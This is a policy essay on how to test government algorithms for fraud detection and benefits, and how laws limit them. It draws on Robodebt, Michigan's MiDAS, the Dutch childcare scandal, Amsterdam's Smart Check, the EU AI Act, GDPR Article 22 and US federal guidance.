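Most of the principles for limiting government automation depend partly on how often a system is wrong, and about whom. An agency can learn much of this before the system affects anyone by running it on real cases and having staff check the results. But accuracy figures are easy to misread, especially when the system is meant to detect something rare, such as benefit fraud.

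### How a fairly accurate system makes mostly false accusations

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 1 percent of them commit fraud. A system catches 80 percent of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest claimants.

- Fraudsters flagged: 80% of 1,000 = 800
- Honest claimants flagged: 5% of 99,000 = 4,950
- Total flagged: 800 + 4,950 = 5,750
- Share of flags that are wrong: 4,950 ÷ 5,750 = 86%

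The system wrongly flags only one in twenty honest claimants for fraud, but about six in seven of the people it flags are honest because honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1. It classifies 94,850 of the 100,000 claimants correctly, so a supplier could truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate, even though a program that never flagged anyone would be 99 percent accurate.

The table shows what happens when one number changes at a time.

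| Claimants who commit fraud | Fraudsters caught | Honest claimants flagged | People flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 5,750 | 86% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 5,950 | 83% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.5% | 1,295 | 38% |
| 3% | 80% | 5% | 7,250 | 67% |

Catching every fraudster would barely raise the share of accusations that are correct, but cutting the false positive rate to 0.5 percent would raise it a great deal. The system would then flag only 495 honest people along with the 800 fraudsters, though more than a third of its accusations would still be false. For nine in ten to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one honest claimant in 1,100.

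The last row uses a more realistic fraud rate. An advisory council of benefit recipients and advocates in Amsterdam put the share of fraudulent welfare applications at around 3 percent, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). An agency that doesn't know its own rate can estimate it by investigating a random sample of claimants. Its past investigations are unreliable for this purpose because officials chose people who looked suspicious.

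The harm from the false flags depends on what happens after a file is flagged. The 4,950 mistakes waste a clerk's time if the clerk rereads each flagged file, but if the system stops payments automatically, 4,950 honest people lose their income.

### Five questions to answer before deployment

An error rate cannot settle by itself whether an agency should use a system. The agency also needs answers to these questions, in this order:

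1. **What should it compare the system with?** Usually this is the present staff, working on the same cases. A system that wrongly refuses 4 percent of claims is an improvement if officials wrongly refuse 7 percent.
2. **Who bears the errors?** The agency should count them separately for groups such as women, migrants and people with irregular work. It should also check whether the new process moves work or risk from the office to the claimant.
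3. **Can it undo an error?** It can reverse a late payment within days. It can refund a wrongly collected debt, but this does not restore a home or a job that someone has lost in the meantime.
4. **Can the person contest the result?** She has to know that a decision exists, understand the reason for it, and be able to get the evidence that would refute it.
5. **What result would lead the agency not to deploy?** It should write this down before the test, when nobody has yet announced the savings.

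The harder it is to undo or contest an error, the lower the error rate has to be.

### Robodebt: a pilot that managers ignored

Australia's Department of Human Services introduced Robodebt in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. Recipients had reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held totals that employers had reported for longer periods, often a whole year. Software compared the two and asked people to explain any difference. If someone did not reply, or simply confirmed the total, the software divided it evenly among the fortnights. If this average was higher than the earnings the person had reported for a fortnight, the software treated that fortnight as one with undeclared income.

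A casual worker might earn $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings while on benefits. If her employer's record covers the whole year, the software assigns $1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights and calculates that she was overpaid in the 13 when she had no work. Something similar happened to a woman called Ms H in Glenn's *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). She had left a job in November 2010 and then claimed benefits, but the tax data showed her working there all year. The department demanded $5,874.53, which it later reduced to zero.

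Richard Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, described how the new process moved work from officials to recipients. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and used legal powers to get records from employers. The department planned 783,000 interventions for 2016–17 and expected recipients to find the evidence themselves. Some needed payslips from six or seven years earlier, although the tax office tells people with simple affairs to keep records for two years. Some of their employers had closed.

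According to passages from the Royal Commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the department's pilot implied that 60 percent of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. Managers went ahead anyway, and measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. When Glenn asked, the department said it had not modelled how many debts would be too high and how many too low. He suggested checking a sizeable sample, including people who had never replied.

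Glenn nevertheless accepted that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had. He was partly reassured because about 20 percent of the people the department contacted explained the difference and turned out to owe nothing, roughly the same share as under the old manual process. But this figure left out false debts against people who never replied, and those were the people whose income the software averaged. He had also not been told the truth. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet.

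Averaging also broke the law on how to calculate benefits, and better accuracy alone would not have made it lawful. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it might be unlawful. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion, but it could not undo all the harm. One woman wrote to the Minister for Social Services that she had lost her job because of the stress of disputing a debt of $4,386.09, which the department later cut to $507.55. The Royal Commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them.

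The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of how the process works. It also recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. An outside expert could have seen the problem with Robodebt's averaging rule just by reading it, without any data.

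### MiDAS: software that could not detect intent

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud. In many cases the software decided by itself that a claimant had committed fraud, and the agency imposed a penalty. The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for two groups:

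| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Reviewers therefore reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent of the total. The Associated Press (2017) reported a higher figure, 93 percent, from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had examined 22,427 cases. The investigators' involvement clearly did not make the findings reliable. The gap between 85 and 44 percent does not measure how much they helped, because they may have received a different kind of case.

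In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS had correctly found an overpayment, but the agency had treated it as fraud even though the claimant had not intended to cheat. An agency that tested only whether MiDAS could find overpayments might have missed this error. In other cases, the employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the claimant had not earned them in the weeks when she claimed benefits. Robodebt made the same timing error.

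A small trial could have exposed a failure this large. If the true reversal rate was 85 percent, investigators re-examining 200 random findings by the computer would have rejected about 170, and rarely fewer than 160 or more than 180. Michigan learned the rate only after it had accused tens of thousands of people.

The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017. At an earlier stage, it owed refunds in only 13 percent of the reversed cases, often because it had never collected the penalty (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Postponing collection therefore makes errors much easier to undo. When the agency settled a lawsuit over MiDAS, it said it would continue to delay collection while an appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance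 Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). This does not protect people who fail to appeal, and none of the claimants in the 62,784 cases had appealed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: who bore the errors

The Dutch government used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles of parents who received childcare benefits. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

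A single error rate for all parents would not have shown that the mistakes fell mainly on migrants. An agency has to compare wrongful accusations between groups to find that out, and other welfare offices have not done this. Rotterdam told reporters that it had never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

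A model can also pick up bias from the officials it is meant to improve on. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using its earlier admission decisions as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the people who made those decisions had. Anyone who tested the program by how often it matched those decisions would have counted the discrimination as accuracy. Testers need a better standard, such as a fresh investigation by people who do not know what the system or the earlier official decided.

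### Smart Check: a system that Amsterdam tested and dropped

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 with these scandals in mind. When someone applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Smart Check was meant to replace this first screening. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score, and sent investigators any application that scored above 0.56. The designers left out nationality, gender and age. They chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

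The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators looked again at the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
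| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth. A technical fix cannot remove this conflict. Suppose a model flags the same share of two groups and is wrong about the same share of those it flags. It then wrongly flags the same share of each group. But if a smaller share of one group is blameless, those mistakes fall on a smaller share of its members, so each blameless member of that group is more likely to be flagged. Only a model that never flags anyone wrongly could avoid this.

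Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group as a whole would bear the same burden of wrongful investigation. In training the model, the team gave less weight to examples of people of non-Western nationality whose applications had deserved investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the opposite for people of Western nationality. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost equal shares of wrongful flags. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between parents and other applicants. The model also seemed to be 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

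In 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. The improvement over caseworkers disappeared. The model flagged more people than they did and was no better at picking the right ones. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, because the training data did not resemble the real applicants. More than half of the people in those data deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of actual recipients. Based on the table's figures for Dutch applicants, the first model caught about 44 percent of those who deserved investigation and flagged 26 percent of those who did not. If only 7 percent deserved investigation and those rates stayed the same, 89 percent of the flags would be wrong, compared with 40 percent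 in the table.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for some of it. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men. If the rate for women were 22 percent higher, the model would wrongly flag about 146 women and 120 men. Chance alone could produce a gap that large about once in thirteen trials. A few hundred cases are enough to reveal failures as large as those of MiDAS, but a fair test of bias may need several thousand.

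Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because he could not justify a biased algorithm. The project had cost roughly €535,000, less than a quarter of the €2.4 million the city had hoped to save each year. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, marks Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

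Amsterdam then went back to its caseworkers, although its own tests had shown that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that this was also a choice to accept bias. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought no amount of testing could justify judging people by predictions about their behaviour. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a system could make just as many mistakes but do much less harm, since most mistakes would only lead to an unnecessary letter.

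### Where automation helps, and how to test language models

Officials can make enough errors that a good system would make fewer. In Amsterdam, more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. In Michigan, administrative judges reversed or changed 41 percent of the unemployment agency's appealed decisions in the year to September 2016, a year after staff had taken over all fraud decisions. That figure may overstate the agency's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Software can also shorten waits without refusing anyone. The US Social Security Administration, for example, uses it to pick out the disability claims most likely to succeed.

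Governments have mostly used language models to assist caseworkers. In April 2025 the British Home Office published an evaluation of two such tools for asylum cases. One summarised interview transcripts and saved about 23 minutes per case, while the other searched information about applicants' home countries and saved about 37 minutes. But 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed those summaries from the trial. At these rates, using the first tool in 1,000 cases would save about 380 hours and produce 90 faulty summaries. Whether it is worth using depends on whether caseworkers notice the faults and how many of the faults concern facts that decide the claim.

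Time savings alone cannot show whether the decisions are right. An agency could take several hundred closed cases, including some that courts overturned on appeal, and divide them at random between caseworkers who read the whole file and caseworkers who see the model's summary first. Specialists would then judge the decisions without knowing which method each caseworker had used. They should look especially for omissions, because a caseworker cannot tell from a fluent summary that an applicant's account of torture is missing. The agency should also run the same file through the model several times to see whether the answer changes, and repeat the whole test when the supplier replaces the model.

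### The people who wait while an agency tests

People may go without money while a new system is being tested. Suppose the system would cut the wait for a benefit from eight weeks to two, in an office that receives 5,000 claims a month. A three-month test would make 15,000 people wait six weeks longer than necessary, or 90,000 weeks in total. Suppose also that the system would wrongly refuse 450 of these people (3 percent), whom officials would have approved, and that each refusal takes 40 weeks to correct. Immediate deployment would then cause 18,000 weeks of waiting through wrongful refusals, so the office should skip the test if it judges only by total waiting time.

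This calculation assumes that the office already knows the 3 percent error rate, which the test is meant to measure. If the true rate were 20 percent, errors would add 120,000 weeks of waiting, and the test would be worth the delay. The total also treats six more weeks of waiting as equally bad for everyone, although someone who goes 40 weeks without income can lose her home. Some people also never appeal, so the errors in their cases last much longer.

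An agency can avoid much of the delay from testing. It can test a system on closed cases while staff continue to handle new ones, as Amsterdam did at first. If the early results are good, the system could start by approving clear claims, while officials still decide on every refusal. Some claimants would get faster decisions right away, and the agency could keep checking a random sample of approvals.

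Delay is a weak objection to testing systems that look for past overpayments, because nobody has to wait longer for a benefit. Robodebt pursued discrepancies going back to 2010, so another year of checking would only have delayed some revenue. The department started the automated version with 1,000 cases in July 2016 and began the full rollout in September. Glenn thought it should have expanded more slowly and tested the system more thoroughly with recipients and staff.

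## Writing the limit into law

The official in charge of Amsterdam's Smart Check chose to drop it, but Australian managers launched Robodebt when they should have stopped after its pilot. A binding rule can take the choice of whether to deploy a system away from the agency. Governments have tried five techniques: forbidding certain uses, imposing duties that increase with a system's impact, giving people a right against solely automated decisions, ordering agencies to stop using any system that lacks set safeguards, and letting permission expire unless someone renews it.

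### A list of forbidden uses

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act lists practices that are off limits to companies and public bodies alike. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. In the version that the European Union passed in 2024, the ones that matter most to governments cover systems that:

- score people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did;
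- predict whether someone will commit a crime, based solely on a profile or on personality traits;
- build facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation;
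- identify people in public places in real time for the police.

Military, defence and national security uses are outside the Act altogether. Each member state also decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies.

The police ban has wide exceptions. Officers may use live facial recognition to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. They may also use it to find a suspect in a listed serious crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. They must always be looking for a particular person, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve the use beforehand. In an emergency they can start at once and apply within 24 hours, but if the application fails they must stop immediately and delete everything they gathered. The exceptions apply only in countries that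 have passed a law allowing them. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, which fall under the Act's milder rules for high-risk systems.

For a welfare office, the most important ban is the one on social scoring, and whether it covers a system depends heavily on the data used. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, an agency may estimate the risk of fraud from lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit, but not from a spouse's nationality, the household's internet connection or behaviour on social media. One of the Commission's examples of a forbidden system profiles parents by criteria such as low income and dual nationality, and officials then stop payments and demand money back. This example closely resembles the system in the Dutch childcare scandal.

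The ban still applies when an official makes the final decision, if the score plays a sufficiently important role in it. Extra inspections can count as unfavourable treatment even if the person suffers no particular harm. The agency has to show regulators that its scoring is justified. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which may read the ban more narrowly or more broadly.

Courts have had little occasion to do so. Regulators have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, found no announced action over social scoring. Agencies may have quietly dropped doubtful systems, or regulators may not have looked for them.

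### Duties that rise with impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making names no forbidden uses. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the federal administration, issued it in 2019 and has revised it several times, most substantially in 2023 and 2025. It binds federal departments that use software to make decisions about people or to help officials make them. Before launching a system, the department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, with questions about matters such as whose rights and interests the decision affects and how easily someone could reverse it. The answers produce a score, calculated as a percentage of the maximum, that places the system at one of four levels.

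| Level | Score | Expected effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The software |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The software |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | Only a person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | Only a person |

Other duties, such as outside expert review and staff training, also get stricter from level to level. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the points available for precautions, the Treasury Board's method deducts 15 percent from the impact score. A system that scored 58 percent would then drop below 50 and move from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the decision. This rewards careful departments, but good paperwork can also remove the strongest protection from a decision that matters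 just as much to the person concerned.

The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so it has a reason to describe the effects as mild. It must publish the result, which lets outsiders object. The immigration department gave a Level II rating to a tool that sorts visitor visa applications. The tool can find routine applicants eligible without an officer's assessment, but only officers can refuse anyone. Level II would have permitted automatic refusals, but Canada allowed automation mainly where an error favours the applicant.

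The AI Act has a similar tier below its bans. The European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) lists areas such as biometrics, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts, where systems must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies them, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A ministry that buys a benefits system in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

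### A right against solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. The last exception matters most to governments, because it lets a parliament pass a law to automate tax or benefit decisions, which an agency could not do on its own initiative.

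The weak point of Article 22 was the word "solely". An agency could have software calculate a score, have an official accept it, and call the result a human decision. The EU Court of Justice largely closed this gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could not have got a useful explanation from either company, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they do not invoke it.

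The ruling also affects public bodies. Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. The employment service had argued that its advisers made the decisions, but the court considered that the estimate could itself be an automated decision if it largely determined what the advisers did. In another case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU court held that people have a right to meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind their score, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. Without this information, people would find it hard to show that an official relied too heavily on the score.

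The Court left national judges to decide what counts as "strongly". A caseworker who follows a score in 98 of 100 cases may be relying on it too much, or the score may be right in those 98 cases. To tell which, an agency would need records of how officials treated the scores, including the cases in which they disagreed with them.

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may make most significant decisions by software alone. They must tell the people affected, let them make their case and contest the decision, and provide a human reviewer if asked. The old restriction survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if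 no person is meaningfully involved in it, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

The British version puts the effort on the person the decision harms, though it may suit someone who wants a quick answer and can appeal if it is wrong. A right that depends on the person complaining would have done little for the Michigan claimants who never appealed. The European Commission has also moved towards loosening the rule. In November 2025 it proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and making clear that a company may automate a contract decision even if a person could have made it.

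### Safeguards or stop

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on 3 April 2025. It directs US federal agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to stop using high-impact AI that lacks minimum safeguards. The memorandum set a "principal basis" test for identifying high-impact AI, quoted in Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, and merged the Biden administration's separate categories for effects on rights and effects on safety.

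According to the National Law Review, agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, assess its impact before and during use, train staff, allow people to intervene, and offer remedies or appeals to those it affects. They must pause or end use of a system that does not comply. This is the closest these laws come to a moratorium with an exit condition, since an agency may resume using the system once the safeguards are in place.

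An agency can also waive a safeguard if its chief AI officer finds in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies must track their waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them to the public, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The officer works for the agency that wants to keep the system, so publication is the main check on unjustified waivers.

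Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done to meet the deadline. Some had put the safeguards in place, others still had a few steps to complete, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Others had reclassified systems as not high-impact, which removes the need for safeguards or a waiver. Each agency decides for itself whether a system is high-impact, and has a strong incentive to decide that it isn't.

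OMB published the federal inventory eleven days after the deadline. Brookings found gaps in its information on risk controls, so an outsider usually could not have found out whether a system should have been switched off. The gaps do not prove that safeguards were missing, since an agency might have tested its software and left a box empty.

### Expiry and fresh authorisation

A sunset clause ends a permission on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Those who want to keep an AI system in use must therefore find the votes to renew the permission, whereas under most laws those who want to stop a system must find the votes or win in court.

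France put an expiry date in its 2023 law on the Paris Olympics. The law let the police test software that scans camera footage for events such as abandoned bags and sudden crowd movements, without facial recognition, until 31 March 2025. Parliament voted to extend the trial to 2027, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because legislators had attached it to an unrelated bill on transport security. The government then put an extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. Officials still wanted the software, but because the authorization had an expiry date, they had to ask for it again in public.

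New York's legislature tried a different form of repeated scrutiny in the LOADinG Act, which the governor signed on 21 December 2024. *N.Y. State Tech. Law § 402*, as first enacted, required "continued and operational meaningful human review" whenever a state agency used an automated system to deliver public assistance or in ways that materially affected anyone's rights, safety or welfare. Agencies also had to assess each system's impact before introducing it and at least every two years afterwards. According to BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, they had to send the assessments to the governor and legislature and publish them, though they could redact some sensitive information. If an assessment found biased results, the agency had to stop using the system.

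The human review requirement was due to begin on 21 December 2025 but never took effect. *New York LOADinG Act Amended*, from the privacy law newsletter Byte Back, reports that the governor signed amendments on 14 February 2025, eight weeks after the original act, removing the duties of human review and impact assessment. The remaining provisions are mostly disclosure, through an inventory of the AI that state agencies use, and protection for state employees whose work the software might take over. Anyone who relies on a summary of the 2024 act could easily but wrongly believe that the human review requirement protects New Yorkers on public assistance.

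Repeated authorisation can also come from a contract. In *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis based on work with residents of Montréal, Mushkani (2026) proposes that cities periodically recommission the AI they use to assess and plan public space, with sunset clauses in the procurement rules. A city can do this without a new law, and it gets a chance to review each system before paying for another term. But renewal may become routine, especially if the staff who once did the work have left and the city has no other way to do it.

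### A treaty duty to consider a moratorium

The laws described so far concern how governments and companies use AI within one jurisdiction, while calls for a global halt mostly concern training. The treaty provision that comes closest to linking the two is Article 16 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" or other measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan.

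This is a duty to consider a halt, and each state judges for itself whether a use is incompatible. A government that examined live facial recognition and found it acceptable would still comply. The article covers only uses of AI, so it gives no basis for limiting training compute. States may exempt activities that protect national security, and the convention does not cover national defence. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council, and binds only the states that ratify it.

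Campaigners can still use the convention. Citizens of a state that has ratified it can ask which uses their government assessed and what it concluded, and the parties will meet to discuss how they apply the treaty. If several parties banned the same use, that would be the start of an international red line like those the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* sought by the end of 2026, but without the inspections its organisers had in mind.

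### Which of these laws would stop a system that ranks families

Suppose a child-protection office receives more reports than its social workers can follow up. It buys software that gives each reported family a risk score based on earlier reports, school attendance, benefit records and the parents' mental health treatment. Social workers start with the highest-scoring families. They decide whether to visit a family, and only a court can remove a child.

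As written, most of the rules would not bind this office. Canada's directive covers federal departments and the OMB memorandum covers US federal agencies, but provinces, states and counties run most child protection in those countries. The table shows what would happen if the office had to follow each rule.

| Rule | Would it stop the ranking? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Only in a harsher form | Where the data come from and what a high score leads to |
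| Canada's directive | No | A person already makes the final decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Possibly, unless a national law authorises it | How strongly social workers rely on the score |
| UK act of 2025 | Possibly, because it uses health data | Whether social workers are meaningfully involved |
| M-25-21 | Only if safeguards are missing and nobody waives them | Whether the score is a principal basis for the visits |
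| New York's act as first passed | Only if human review is missing or an assessment finds bias | The quality of the review and the assessment |
| New York's act as amended | No | The agency only has to disclose the system |
| A sunset clause | Yes, on the set date | Whether the legislature renews it |

The European Commission describes a similar case as an example of a forbidden system. An agency profiles families using the parents' mental health, unemployment and social behaviour in several unrelated contexts, and officials then take children away, even over minor matters such as a missed doctor's appointment or a traffic fine. The office here looks only at families someone has reported and uses the score to decide which to visit first, so its treatment of them is much easier to justify. It would come closer to being banned if it scored every family in the city or added traffic fines to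 the data. If the software predicted whether a parent would commit a crime such as assault, based only on a profile, the separate ban on predicting crimes could apply.

Under Article 22, a court would first have to decide whether a visit affects a family significantly. It probably does, since a visit can open an investigation that lasts for months. If social workers work down the list without reading the files, the SCHUFA judgment suggests that the software has made the decision, and the office would need a law to authorise it. The same software could be lawful in an office where social workers regularly change the order. In Britain the parents' health data would bring back the stricter rule, but only if no social worker was meaningfully involved. The next section examines the evidence on whether such involvement makes much difference in practice.

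The ranking also affects the families at the bottom of the list. If the software gives a low score to a home where a child is in danger, nobody may visit for weeks, and neither the child nor the parents will complain. Rights and appeals work badly here, because the person the error harms does not know about it. Testing before deployment, which Canada's directive and the OMB memorandum both require, is more likely to find such errors. But if a rule stopped the software, the office would still have too few social workers and would have to decide whom to visit first some other way, such as by the order in which reports arrived.

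### Whether fixed lists age worse than flexible tests

A list of prohibited AI uses can cover only what legislators have thought of. When the EU adopted the list in Article 5 of the AI Act in 2024, it did not ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into realistic naked images of the person. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explaining in the preamble that such systems had since come into widespread use. They added bans on AI that makes intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, about two and a half years after the EU adopted the original list. In the meantime, prosecutors could use criminal law.

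A broad ban can also catch harmless uses, so the preamble has to explain that the new rule does not cover medical simulations or unrealistic artistic nudes. Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2018 that AI is too varied for a single set of rules and recommended considering separate rules for each sector. On that view, the limit on software that ranks families belongs in child-protection law, where legislators can specify which records a social worker may use and what must happen before a visit.

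Defenders of lists reply that a flexible test gives agencies too many ways to avoid restrictions. Their best evidence comes from the United States, where OMB's test let agencies reclassify systems or waive the safeguards, and New York dropped its requirements before they took effect. In Europe, the regulation that lengthened the list of bans also postponed the duties for high-risk systems by sixteen months. The European Union attributed the delay partly to technical standards that were not ready. A ban needs fewer such standards because a company can comply by not selling the system.

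But the bans may have lasted partly because they restrict governments little. Police kept exceptions for their most serious cases, and welfare offices can still score claimants for fraud if they use relevant data. Some of the bans also depend on flexible tests, such as whether the treatment of a parent is "disproportionate" or whether the maker of an image generator took "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent abuse.

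Some of the clearest court victories against government systems relied on laws that do not mention AI. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, which combined government records to look for welfare fraud, on human rights grounds. Poland abandoned its system for profiling unemployed people after its constitutional court ruled against it. Human rights and constitutional law set very flexible tests, but judges applied them in both cases. American agencies, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves whether the OMB memorandum covers their software and whether to waive its safeguards. A legislature that prefers a flexible test could let someone outside the agency grant exceptions, as the AI Act does when it requires police to ask a judge before using live facial recognition.

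## Checking whether human review works as a limit

The most common limit on government AI is that software may advise but a person must decide. Canada's directive requires this for its two highest impact levels, and European privacy law takes a similar approach to decisions that seriously affect someone. The limit protects people only if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong and changes the result. Researchers have tested whether police officers, recruiters, bankers and judges do this, and many did badly.

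### What the rules expect of a reviewer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion and may overrule the software; ten of these concern risk scores in American criminal courts and in the child welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The other seven require "meaningful" human input.

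Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask. Bans on solely automated decisions allow the rubber-stamping that the EU court later restricted in the SCHUFA case. Officials who use their discretion often overrule the software when it is right. No policy defines meaningful input, but together they suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree with the software, should understand how it works, and should weigh all the evidence. Green found that freedom to disagree and explanations of the software usually don't improve decisions, and that people who have seen a score rarely weigh the other evidence independently.

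Agencies often buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which can be harder than the original job. The courts have not solved this problem either. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it anyway, but Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence.

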